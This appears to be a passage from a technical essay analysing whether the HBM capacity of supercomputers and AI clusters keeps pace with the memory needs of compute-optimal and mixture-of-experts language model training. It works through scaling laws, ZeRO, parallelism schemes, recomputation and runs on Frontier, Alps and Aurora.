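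Colossus had a 16-bit peak of about 266 exaFLOP/s, which gives 0.000093 bytes of HBM per FLOP/s. In 64-bit arithmetic, where an H100 or H200 does 67 teraFLOP/s, its peak was about 14.6 exaFLOP/s, more than five times LineShine's. That gives 0.0017 bytes of HBM per FLOP/s, just below El Capitan's 0.0020. By TOP500 standards, then, this AI cluster is much bigger than other recent machines, but its balance of memory and arithmetic is fairly normal.

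Its successor, Colossus 2, is also in Tennessee and is now owned by SpaceX. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists it as the world's largest AI data centre. Every 100,000 B300s in such a centre add 29 petabytes of HBM, five times El Capitan's total.

A program cannot use a cluster's combined memory as if it were one memory. An H100 reads its own HBM at 3,350 gigabytes per second, but Epoch AI gives a maximum of 900 for its links to other GPUs in the same server, and 128 for PCIe, which carries data to the network and other servers. PCIe has become only four times faster since 2011, or about 12 percent a year. A model spread over thousands of chips can therefore run slowly even with plenty of memory, if the chips have to exchange data too often.

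## How much memory a training run needs in theory

As language model training runs get larger, their memory needs grow even more slowly than those of Linpack or a weather simulation. Under the usual rule for choosing a model's size, a run with a hundred times as much arithmetic needs only ten times as much memory.

### Memory-bounded scaling

*Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup* (Sun and Ni, 1993) compares three ways to use a larger computer: finishing the same problem sooner, solving a larger problem in the same time, or solving the largest problem that fits in memory. Memory limits the second only when the larger problem no longer fits.

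Suppose a program's memory need grows as the power p of the number of operations. If runs keep the same length, the memory needed per FLOP/s changes each year by

break-even factor = g^(p − 1)

where g is the annual growth factor of FLOP/s. Capacity gets tighter if the machine's memory ratio falls faster than this, and looser if it falls more slowly. The table uses Kogge and Resnick's growth factor of 1.90 a year.

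| Kind of work | p | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of operations on each byte | 1 | 1.00 |
| Three-dimensional physics | 3/4 | 0.85 |
| Linpack | 2/3 | 0.81 |
| Training a language model | 1/2 | 0.73 |

*High Performance Computing 1*, a set of university lecture slides, calls the physics case the "3/4 rule". It warns that better algorithms may overturn the rule, and that some data-heavy programs will still need a byte per FLOP/s or more. Any fall in the ratio of memory to computing speed hurts those programs. *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing*, a report by the JASON group of scientific advisers to the US government, warned of this problem, saying that the cost of maintaining the ratio would eventually limit how much data a computation could work on. Of the four cases, training can tolerate the largest fall in the ratio. Its value of 1/2 follows from two facts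 about how developers train models.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes that training stores for each parameter with Adam, a widely used optimizer, in mixed precision. This method does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps 32-bit records. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each. A 32-bit copy of the parameter takes 4, and Adam's two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, take 4 each:

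2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes

Together these make up the model state. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes up 3 gigabytes as a finished model but 24 gigabytes in training. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure of 16 bytes per parameter.

### How large should the model be?

A developer with a fixed number of FLOP can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find which combination of model size and amount of text gives the lowest loss, a measure of the error in predicting the next token. A model trained with the best combination is called compute-optimal.

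"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best mix of parameters and training tokens in three ways. It took the lowest loss that any training run had reached at each FLOP count, varied the size of the model at nine fixed FLOP budgets, and fitted a formula to all the results. The best number of parameters grew as training FLOP to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

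The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens using the same amount of arithmetic. At 16 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's model state needed 1.1 terabytes of memory, a quarter of Gopher's 4.5.

With D = 20N, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², and so

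N = √(C ÷ 120)

model state = 16 × √(C ÷ 120) bytes

Memory need grows as the square root of the arithmetic, which is where the 1/2 in the table comes from.

Later work has mostly supported the square-root rule, though the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph. They found that the third method's fitting software had stopped too early, and that its formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Their corrected fit gives about 20, with parameters growing as compute to the power 0.51. For the compute budget Chinchilla shared with Gopher, the corrected fit gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla's actual figures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio also holds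 under different ways of counting parameters.

The ratio varies more between datasets. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the limits of AI training, the developers of Llama 3 measured an optimum of about 40 tokens per parameter. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), the optimum for dense models is only about 5. Going from 5 to 40 reduces the memory needed by a factor of less than three, because memory is inversely proportional to the square root of the ratio.

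It would matter more if the best ratio of tokens to parameters changed as runs got larger. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual formula wrongly treats the benefits of parameters and tokens as independent. With their corrected formula, the best ratio falls with compute on Farseer, a public set of training runs, but rises on their own runs. Their results imply that the best number of parameters grows as compute to a power between 0.46 and 0.57. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that it grows as the square root of compute in both the Chinchilla and the Farseer data. So the two papers disagree even about the Farseer runs, though the exponent does seem to be close to one half.

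### A worked example

Take a machine with a peak of 10^18 FLOP/s that trains for 90 days at 40 percent of its peak:

C = 10^18 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

N = √(3.1 × 10^24 ÷ 120) = 161 billion parameters

The model state is 2.6 terabytes. About 1,000 H100s provide this rate in 16-bit arithmetic, and together they hold 80 terabytes of HBM, about thirty times the size of the model state. The table repeats the calculation for a single H100 and for a million of them.

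| H100s | Training FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Model state | HBM | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 5.1 billion | 0.1 trillion | 81 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes | 102% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 161 billion | 3.2 trillion | 2.6 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 5.1 trillion | 102 trillion | 81 terabytes | 80 petabytes | 0.1% |

Memory is tightest on the smallest machine. A single H100 can't quite hold the model it could train in the time available, while a million H100s would use a thousandth of their memory. The million-chip machine could have 1/32 as much memory per FLOP and still use no larger a share of it than the thousand-chip machine.

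Even LineShine, which has little HBM for its speed, has more than enough by this measure. At its 16-bit peak of 11 exaFLOP/s, the same 90 days of training would produce a model with 530 billion parameters. The model state would take up 8.5 terabytes, or 0.6 percent of LineShine's HBM.

These shares assume that the chips divide one copy of the model state among them. In the simplest way of training on many chips, each chip holds a full copy, so the model state must fit in a single chip's memory however many chips there are. Engineers can avoid this limit in several ways, all of which add some communication or time.

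### The break-even rate

For compute-optimal training, memory has to grow at least as fast as the square root of arithmetic. When arithmetic grows by a factor of 1.90 a year, memory must grow by a factor of 1.38, so the ratio can be multiplied by

1 ÷ √1.90 = 0.73

each year without capacity getting tighter. Kogge and Resnick's observed factor was 0.75. The ratio fell at almost exactly the rate that training could tolerate, and over twenty years the spare capacity would have about doubled. This is a coincidence, since nobody was designing these machines to train language models.

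The estimates overlap too much to tell whether memory per FLOP has fallen faster or slower than the break-even rate. The exponents from 0.46 to 0.57 put the annual break-even factor between 0.71 and 0.76, and the survey's figures for the decline run from 0.71 to 0.80. At the extremes of these ranges, capacity could have become anywhere from four times tighter to twelve times looser in twenty years. But even if its memory fell by a factor of four, the thousand-chip machine in the example would still have eight times what its model state needs.

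The choice of scaling rule makes a bigger difference. Before Chinchilla, the accepted advice was to make a model 5.5 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this advice partly to experiments that used the same training schedule for runs of every length. Under that rule, memory need would have grown as compute to the power 0.74, and the break-even factor would have been 0.85. A ratio falling by a quarter a year would then have made capacity tighter by 11 percent a year.

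The break-even factor also depends on how fast arithmetic speed grows. When speed grows more slowly, memory per FLOP can fall less before memory growth lags behind need. From the K computer to LineShine, the leading machine's speed rose 243-fold, so the need for memory rose about 16-fold, but memory rose only ninefold. The leading supercomputers' memory relative to need has therefore fallen by a factor of 1.7 since 2011, even though their memory per FLOP has fallen more slowly than 25 percent a year.

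Memory per FLOP in AI clusters has fallen more slowly than the break-even rate. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems grow by a factor of 3.55 a year, for which the break-even factor is 0.53, a decline of 47 percent a year. Much of the systems' growth comes from buying more chips, which leaves the ratio unchanged. On Nvidia's flagship chips, memory per 16-bit FLOP fell by only about 15 percent a year from the V100 to Rubin. The essay projects that growth would slow to a factor of about 1.4 a year if spending stopped rising, because it would then come from cheaper computing alone. The break-even factor would be 0.85, which is the same as the 15 percent annual decline on Nvidia's chips.

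### Activations and batch size

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the machine saves during the forward pass and uses to compute gradients during the backward pass. The amount depends on how many tokens the machine processes at once. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, GPT-2 needs about 60 gigabytes of activations to process 32 sequences of a thousand tokens, more than twice the size of its model state. Storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest reduces this to about 8 gigabytes but increases arithmetic by a third.

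Activations grow more slowly than model state as models get larger. With recomputation, a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 60 gigabytes for the activations of 32 sequences, while its model state takes 1,600 gigabytes. If each sequence is a thousand tokens long, each token takes just under 2 megabytes. The thousand-chip machine has 77 terabytes left after storing its model state, enough for roughly 30 million tokens at once.

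Larger training runs use larger batches. Beyond the critical batch size, adding more tokens to a batch hardly reduces the number of training steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that this size changes with the total number of training tokens but hardly at all with the size of the model. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the machine can process it in pieces and add up the gradients before adjusting the parameters. A shortage of memory for activations therefore slows training before it limits the size of the model.

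Rajbhandari and colleagues describe temporary buffers that can take another 4 bytes per parameter. They also describe extreme cases in which training ran out of usable memory with more than 30 percent still free, because the free space was in scattered pieces. Doubling the 16 bytes per parameter to allow for both would raise the share of HBM used in the thousand-chip example from 3 to 6 percent.

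### Training a smaller model for longer

Many developers deliberately choose a model below the compute-optimal size, because a smaller one costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for lowering the training loss on a fixed budget. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version had about 1,900. For k tokens per parameter, the size of the model is

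N = √(C ÷ 6k)

At 1,900 tokens per parameter, the thousand-chip machine would train a model with 16.5 billion parameters. Its model state would take up 264 gigabytes, a tenth of what the compute-optimal model would need.

The same option is open to a developer whose machine is short of memory. The fitted formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives an idea of the cost. At Chinchilla's budget, a model of half the best size, trained on twice as many tokens, reaches the loss of a compute-optimal run with 84 percent of the compute. At a quarter of the best size the figure is 52 percent, and at a tenth it is 18 percent. A mild shortage of memory wastes some arithmetic but doesn't stop the run. (The last figure is little better than a guess, since Videau and colleagues found that formulas of this type are several percent off when parameters and tokens are far out of balance, and the whole difference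 in loss here is about 3 percent.)

### Mixture-of-experts models

The most important assumption is that a model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, those the token passes through, but memory has to hold all the model's parameters, along with their gradients and optimizer state.

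Sparse models, which use only a small share of their parameters per token, also want more text. *Slowdown After 2028* takes its figures from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). A model that activates one part in 8 does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that activates one part in 32 with about six times as many. With 20 tokens for a dense model, that means 60 and 120. The thousand-chip machine would then train these models:

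| Stored parameters per active one | Active parameters | Stored parameters | Model state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 161 billion | 161 billion | 2.6 terabytes |
| 8 | 93 billion | 740 billion | 11.9 terabytes |
| 32 | 66 billion | 2.1 trillion | 33.6 terabytes |

The 32-fold model needs 13 times as much memory as the dense one for the same arithmetic. This figure is somewhat too high, because the share applies only to experts, and every token also passes through layers without experts. Still, model state takes up 42 percent of the HBM, compared with 3 percent for the dense model.

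Newer chips and lower precision reduce the spare memory further. A Rubin GPU does 17.5 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so 57 of them match the speed of the thousand H100s but hold only 16.5 terabytes.

| Machine | Dense | 8-fold | 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s, H100 at 16 bits | 3.2% | 15% | 42% |
| 10^18 FLOP/s, Rubin at 8 bits | 16% | 72% | 204% |
| 10^21 FLOP/s, H100 at 16 bits | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
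| 10^21 FLOP/s, Rubin at 8 bits | 0.5% | 2.3% | 6.5% |

At 16 bytes per parameter, the small Rubin machine doesn't have enough HBM to hold the state of its 32-fold model. The machine a thousand times larger has about fifteen times the HBM it needs for its own 32-fold model, even though that model is much bigger. As with dense models, total memory runs short mainly on small clusters.

How sparse a model should be depends on the hardware as well as the number of FLOP. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, Amazon, 2026) found that for a fixed number of FLOP, loss kept falling as models got sparser, up to about 67 stored parameters per active one, the sparsest in its data. Hardware limited the sparsity because every layout has to fit in the chips' memory, and spreading more experts over more chips requires more communication. On 512 B200s, the sparsest models took 1.7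 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest.

The paper also works through a case with 32 B200s and five days for training. The sparsest model would have had the lowest loss if it could have finished training in time, but models with more than about 25 stored parameters per active one were too slow. Their large memory need slowed training too much well before the memory was full, so the best model for that machine was less sparse.

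A mixture-of-experts model can also be the better choice when memory is scarce. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion stored parameters on equal compute. The models with two or four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one because they needed less arithmetic per token and so could train on more text. This advantage disappears as compute grows and memory does not. The researchers calculated that the best number of experts for a finished model that has to run on a single H100 was at least 32 for a budget of 10^21 FLOP, 8 for 10^23, and one (a dense model) for 10^24. With eight H100s, 16 experts were still best at 10^24.

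Sparse models change the square-root rule only if the best degree of sparsity rises with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling laws, not the exponents. In that case, moving from dense to 32-fold models causes a single 13-fold jump in memory need, which then grows as the square root of compute again. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a Tencent study with 446 experiments, found instead that the best share of active parameters shrinks as models grow. Memory need would then grow faster than the square root of compute, and the supercomputer trend leaves little room for that. With arithmetic growing by a factor of 1.90 a year and memory per FLOP falling by a quarter, memory keeps up only if stored parameters grow no faster than compute to the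 power 0.55.

Designers may also fill whatever memory they have. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) recommends starting with the most total parameters that fit in memory, because loss falls as that total rises. A sparse model that fills a machine's memory is therefore weak evidence that the memory was too small.

### Datasets

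The machine can read a text dataset from storage during training, so the dataset doesn't have to fit in memory, but the reading has to be fast enough. The thousand-chip machine reads 3.2 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 410,000 a second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 1.7 megabytes a second, less than many home internet connections deliver. The million-chip machine reads 13 million tokens a second, or 52 megabytes a second, which a single hard disk could supply. The rate grows only as the square root of the machine's speed, because a faster machine trains a larger model, which needs more arithmetic per token.

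Images and video take far more bytes per token than text. If a 500-kilobyte picture becomes 1,000 tokens, the thousand-chip machine has to read about 200 megabytes a second and the million-chip machine about 6.5 gigabytes a second. For uncompressed high-definition video, at 6 megabytes and 1,000 tokens per frame, the rates would be about 2.6 and 80 gigabytes a second, respectively. These rates require a proper storage system and a lot of decoding, but not much more memory.

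Training on video needs more memory when a single video is very long. An hour of video at one frame per second would be 3.6 million tokens. If the model has to process them all together, at nearly 2 megabytes of activations per token, that one video takes up almost 7 terabytes, more than twice the model state in the dense example.

Running out of text can also raise the need for memory. *Slowdown After 2028* cites datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens for two recent models, and experiments in which repeating text up to about five times was nearly as good as having new text. A commenter on the essay objected that those experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and that very large datasets may already be repetitive in substance. If five repetitions do work, 40 trillion tokens can serve as 200 trillion. A dense model reaches that limit at 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, about four times the compute of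 the million-chip run. A 32-fold sparse model reaches it at 2 × 10^27 FLOP, less than the compute of that run.

Past that point, a developer who wants to use more compute on the same text has to enlarge the model in proportion. The memory needed then grows as fast as compute, so every fall in memory per FLOP leaves less memory to spare. But at the H100's ratio, the dense model's state would take up only 0.05 percent of HBM when the text ran out, and the sparse model's 1.7 percent. If the ratio then fell by a quarter every year, the dense model would fill the memory after 26 years and the sparse one after 14.

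## Experiments in training models larger than one chip's memory

No single accelerator can hold a trillion-parameter model during training, though a thousand together easily can. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model state takes up 16 terabytes, while Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore spread the model over many chips, which then have to send each other data or repeat work they have already done. The more time this takes, the less useful a cluster's total memory is for training.

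Two groups have experimented with training nearly the same trillion-parameter model, which makes it a convenient example. It has 128 layers and represents each token as 25,600 numbers. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues ran it on 512 Nvidia A100 chips (*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, 2022). Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues ran it on Frontier (*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, 2023). The memory figures below come from published formulas, applied to 1,024 chips and sequences of 2,048 tokens.

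### Splitting the model state

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and then the chips average their gradients. The example model would need 16,000 gigabytes on every chip. With the 32-gigabyte chips of 2019, this method failed above 1.4 billion parameters.

ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced that year, removes the duplicates in three stages. In stage 1, each of N chips keeps only its own 1/N of the optimizer state, which includes the 32-bit copy of the parameters. Stage 2 also splits the gradients, and stage 3 the 16-bit weights. For P parameters, each chip then stores

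stage 1: (4 + 12/N) × P bytes

stage 2: (2 + 14/N) × P bytes

stage 3: (16/N) × P bytes

With 1,024 chips, the example model needs 4,012 gigabytes per chip in stage 1, 2,014 in stage 2 and 15.6 in stage 3.

The first two stages add no traffic. In ordinary data parallelism, about two numbers per parameter pass through each chip in every step, one to add up the gradients and one to distribute the result. Stages 1 and 2 distribute the updated weights instead of the summed gradients. In stage 3, a chip fetches each layer's weights just before using them, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, and discards them afterwards. Together with adding up the gradients, this takes three numbers per parameter, or 1.5 times the traffic. Stage 3 also needs temporary memory for the fetched weights. One layer of the example has 7.9 billion parameters, so its weights occupy 15.7 gigabytes while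 the chip uses them, as much as the chip's permanent share of the model state.

Whether stage 3 slows training depends on how many tokens each chip processes per step. Three 16-bit numbers for each of a trillion parameters come to 6 terabytes. A node of the Swiss supercomputer Alps has four H100-class chips and 100 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth, so it needs at least 60 seconds to bring in that much. A chip running at 40 percent of its peak does 396 teraFLOP/s, and each token takes 6 × 10^12 FLOP, so in 60 seconds it gets through

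396 × 10^12 × 60 ÷ (6 × 10^12) = 3,960 tokens

With fewer tokens than that, the chip has to wait for the network. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model takes proportionally longer both to send and to compute. On 1,024 chips, 3,960 tokens each make a batch of 4 million tokens. On 4,096 chips they make 16 million, which Dash and colleagues believed in 2023 to be the largest batch anyone had used to train an open model. (This is a best case. It assumes that the network runs at full speed and that the four chips share everything that arrives over their faster internal links.)

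Rajbhandari and colleagues tested stages 1 and 2 but not stage 3. With stage 1, the largest models they could run were about 18 percent smaller than the formula allows. With stage 2 and some further savings, they trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 400 V100s at 38 teraFLOP/s per chip, about 30 percent of peak. Between 64 and 400 chips, doubling the number of chips more than doubled the training speed of a 60-billion-parameter model. With more chips, each one had less model state to store, so it had room for a larger batch and used its arithmetic units better. A shortage of memory can therefore slow training even when the model fits.

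### Splitting matrices and layers

ZeRO divides the storage, but every chip still does the whole model's arithmetic for its own tokens. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic too, by giving each chip in a group a slice of every matrix. Each chip computes part of each result, and the group then adds the parts together. In a group of eight, each chip holds 2,000 of the example's 16,000 gigabytes of model state.

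Tensor parallelism needs fast links between chips because they have to add up their results several times in every layer. Rajbhandari and colleagues tried it on a 40-billion-parameter model across two nodes and got about 5 teraFLOP/s per chip, less than 5 percent of peak. Dash and colleagues advise keeping each tensor-parallel group within one node.

Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different chips. With 64 stages, each group of eight chips holds two of the example's 128 layers and passes its results to the next group. This reduces the state per chip to 31 gigabytes. Neighboring groups send each other only about 105 megabytes per sequence in each direction, which an ordinary network can handle.

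The cost is idle time, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first sequence reaches it, and the first stage has to wait at the end. Engineers reduce the waste by sending many small portions of the batch through the pipeline one after another. For p stages and m portions, the idle time as a share of working time is

(p − 1) ÷ m

Korthikanti and colleagues used 64 stages and 512 sequences, which gives an idle time of 12 percent. On Frontier, Dash and colleagues reduced the idle time to 4 percent by sending 1,600 sequences through each copy of the model. But with six copies running side by side, the batch grew to 19.7 million tokens, and Dash and colleagues warned that training with such large batches might fail to converge.

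The example shows why engineers use tensor parallelism inside a server and pipelines between servers. With full recomputation, each of the eight chips in a group exchanges about 2.5 gigabytes with the others for every sequence. The links inside an A100 server move that much data in about 8 milliseconds, while the network between servers would take 100. The step times that Korthikanti and colleagues report imply that the chips spent roughly 160 milliseconds on each sequence in total.

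*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) gives message sizes for a smaller model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, split into eight pipeline stages and groups of four chips. Each chip exchanges 4.4 gigabytes of gradients with other copies of the model, 134 megabytes with neighbouring stages, and 34 megabytes within its group. The exchange within the group recurs in every layer. The benchmark replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses, and in one comparison a real program took about 2.5 times as long. Its message sizes are therefore a better guide than its speeds.

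Newer hardware lets more chips exchange data quickly. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack links 72 chips at up to 1.8 terabytes per second each. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which gives the rack 20.7 terabytes. The example's whole model state would take 222 gigabytes per chip, so it would fit in one rack.

### Recomputing activations

Activations need their own treatment. Korthikanti and colleagues derived a formula for the bytes that one layer has to save for the backward pass:

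activations per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h)

Here s is the sequence length, b is the number of sequences in progress, h is the number of values per token, and a is the number of attention heads, which compare tokens with one another. With 160 heads, the example needs 5.1 gigabytes per layer to train on one sequence of 2,048 tokens, or 658 gigabytes for all 128 layers.

Tensor parallelism over eight chips reduces this only to 141 gigabytes, because each chip keeps its own copy of some intermediate results. Sequence parallelism, which Korthikanti and colleagues introduced, divides those results by position in the text and brings the total down to 82 gigabytes. Pipelines don't help much, because the first stage has to start 64 sequences before the first one comes back if all 64 stages are to stay busy. Storing two layers of activations for each of those sequences takes as much memory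 as storing every layer of the model for one sequence.

The older solution, full recomputation, saves only the input to each layer and runs the layer again when the chip needs the rest. This reduced the example's activations to 13 gigabytes, but the extra forward pass made each layer take 36 percent longer. Korthikanti and colleagues therefore proposed recomputing only the comparisons between tokens, which take up a lot of memory but require little arithmetic. That left 29 gigabytes and, combined with sequence parallelism, took about 2 percent more time.

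The first 53 gigabytes of savings therefore add almost no time, while saving the next 15 makes each training step about a third longer. With selective recomputation, the example needs about 60 gigabytes, which fits on an 80-gigabyte A100, and a training step took 71 seconds instead of 94. The 512 chips reached 56 percent of their peak. For a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, the same change raised the share of peak from 42 to 54 percent. These are good measurements of how memory affects training speed, because the model and the chips stayed the same.

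Much of this saving has become routine with later software. Dash and colleagues used FlashAttention-2, which compares tokens without storing the full table of results, and it made training up to 30 percent faster. They also used full recomputation, because each of Frontier's GPU dies has only 64 gigabytes of memory.

### Moving state off the chip

A chip can also keep part of the model state in the CPU's memory. Optimizer state is the best candidate, because training uses it only once per step. If two copies of the example share their optimizer state through ZeRO, each chip has 11.7 gigabytes of it. PCIe, the usual link to the CPU, carries up to 64 gigabytes per second each way, so reading the state and writing it back would take about 0.2 seconds. That would add little to the slower A100 run, which took 94 seconds per step.

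Weights are a worse candidate for off-chip storage because the chip needs them twice for every sequence. Fetching the example's 3.9 gigabytes per chip twice would take 0.12 seconds, compared with the 0.16 seconds a chip spends on the sequence, and some of the fetching would be hard to overlap with computation. Rajbhandari and colleagues noted that transfers to and from the CPU could take up half the training time in earlier systems.

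Some recent supercomputers have a much faster link between the CPU's memory and the chip's. According to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), each processor in JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine, combines 96 gigabytes of HBM with 120 gigabytes of CPU memory over a 900-gigabyte-per-second connection. That is seven times the speed of PCIe, counting both directions, which makes it practical to use the CPU's memory as an extension of the chip's.

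ZeRO-Infinity, a later version of ZeRO, can also move model state to flash drives. Korthikanti and colleagues write that such offloading allows training models with trillions of parameters on a few GPUs, but is less efficient and scales poorly, so it is better suited to fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). *ZeroPP* (2024) also warns that offloading can slow training.

The larger problem with using a few chips is computing time. Ten of Summit's nodes together had 16 terabytes of flash, enough for the example's model state. But training the model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the 60 GPUs in those nodes would need more than a thousand years at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak.

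### Fewer bits per parameter

Storing the weights in shorter number formats saves little of the memory used in training. The weights that the chip multiplies with take up only 2 of the 16 bytes per parameter, so storing them in 8 bits saves 1 byte, and storing them in 4 bits saves 1.5. Most of the memory goes to the optimizer's running averages and the 32-bit copy of the parameters.

| What changes | Weights | Gradients | Precise copy | Two averages | Bytes per parameter |
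|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixed precision | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 8-bit averages | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 8-bit averages and weights | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 8-bit averages, 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8.5 |

An 8-bit optimizer therefore saves 6 bytes, four times as much as 4-bit weights. The precise copy is then the largest item, and it is the hardest to shrink because of rounding. Unlike splitting and recomputation, which leave the result of training essentially unchanged, rounding can affect how well the model learns. Rajbhandari and colleagues raise a similar concern about optimizers that save memory by keeping coarser statistics.

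Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, still budgeted the full 16 bytes of memory per parameter on Aurora, the exascale machine at Argonne National Laboratory. But they reduced traffic by summing the gradients in 16 bits instead of the 32 used in the recipe they followed.

The next table shows the example model's memory per chip with each method, on 1,024 chips. The ZeRO rows are alternatives to one another. The rows from tensor parallelism to full recomputation are cumulative, except that full recomputation replaces selective recomputation. The last two rows are alternative additions to the resulting setup.

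| Arrangement | Model state, gigabytes | Activations, gigabytes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy on every chip | 16,000 | 658 | 16,658 |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 4,012 | 658 | 4,670 |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 2,014 | 658 | 2,672 |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 16 | 658 | 674 |
| Tensor parallelism, 8 chips | 2,000 | 141 | 2,141 |
| Pipeline, 64 stages | 31 | 141 | 172 |
| Sequence parallelism | 31 | 82 | 113 |
| Selective recomputation | 31 | 29 | 60 |
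| ZeRO stage 1 between the two copies | 20 | 29 | 48 |
| Full recomputation | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| Optimizer state in CPU memory | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| 8-bit averages | 14 | 13 | 27 |

The totals leave out temporary buffers, including the layer that ZeRO stage 3 has to assemble. The arrangements from selective recomputation onward still fit in 64 gigabytes, though the first barely does.

### Runs on public supercomputers

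Dash and colleagues reached 32 percent of peak with the trillion-parameter model on Frontier, compared with 36 percent for a 175-billion-parameter model and 38 percent for one with 22 billion. Speed per die did not measurably fall when they went from 1,024 to 3,072 GPU dies. They ran the largest model for only ten steps. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take all of Frontier about 300 days, even if each die kept its measured speed at that scale. The model's state would fill only 0.3 percent of the machine's HBM.

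Enough total memory didn't guarantee that a layout would work. To find a good layout for the 175-billion-parameter model, Dash and colleagues had a program try many combinations of settings on 12 or 16 nodes. Together, the nodes had 6 to 8 terabytes of HBM, at least twice the 2.8 terabytes of model state, yet many trials failed, mostly because at least one die ran out of memory. Failures became rarer as the program learned which combinations to avoid.

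*Apertus* (2025) describes the first generation of an open Swiss family of language models, trained on Alps with 15 trillion tokens. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the 70-billion-parameter version on another 2 trillion tokens, including images and sound, using 2,048 of Alps's chips. Training ran at 20 to 33 percent of the chips' peak speed in the main phases, but fell to 17 percent with the longest texts, of 262,144 tokens. It used familiar methods, including sequence parallelism and a pipeline that gives each chip several separate groups of layers.

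Memory capacity can't have determined the size of that run, since twelve of the chips could have held the 1.1 terabytes of model state. Starting jobs, saving and loading the model, and stalls before failures also lowered the effective speed by about 30 percent. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) lists storage bottlenecks and an unstable network among the main problems in training the first version. A power cap keeps Alps's chips from reaching their advertised speed, so the share of peak looks somewhat worse than it should.

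Vooturi and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models on Aurora, whose GPU tiles have 64 gigabytes of memory each, and the larger models needed more methods to fit. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 112 gigabytes on each tile with ordinary data parallelism, but splitting the optimizer state over 3,072 tiles brings this below 30. The 20-billion-parameter model also needed expert parallelism, which places different experts on different tiles and sends tokens to them. The 100- and 220-billion-parameter models needed pipelines and recomputation too. One copy of the largest model occupied 96 tiles and took up roughly 37 gigabytes on each before the optimizer state was split among the copies.

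Two of the smaller Aurora models both use 1.3 billion parameters per token, but one stores 6.9 billion and the other 1.3 billion. After 4 trillion tokens, the larger model averaged 67 percent on standard tests and the smaller one 60 percent. The larger model had reached the smaller one's final score after about an eighth of the tokens. It needed five times as much memory for the same arithmetic per token, which is worthwhile on a machine with spare memory.

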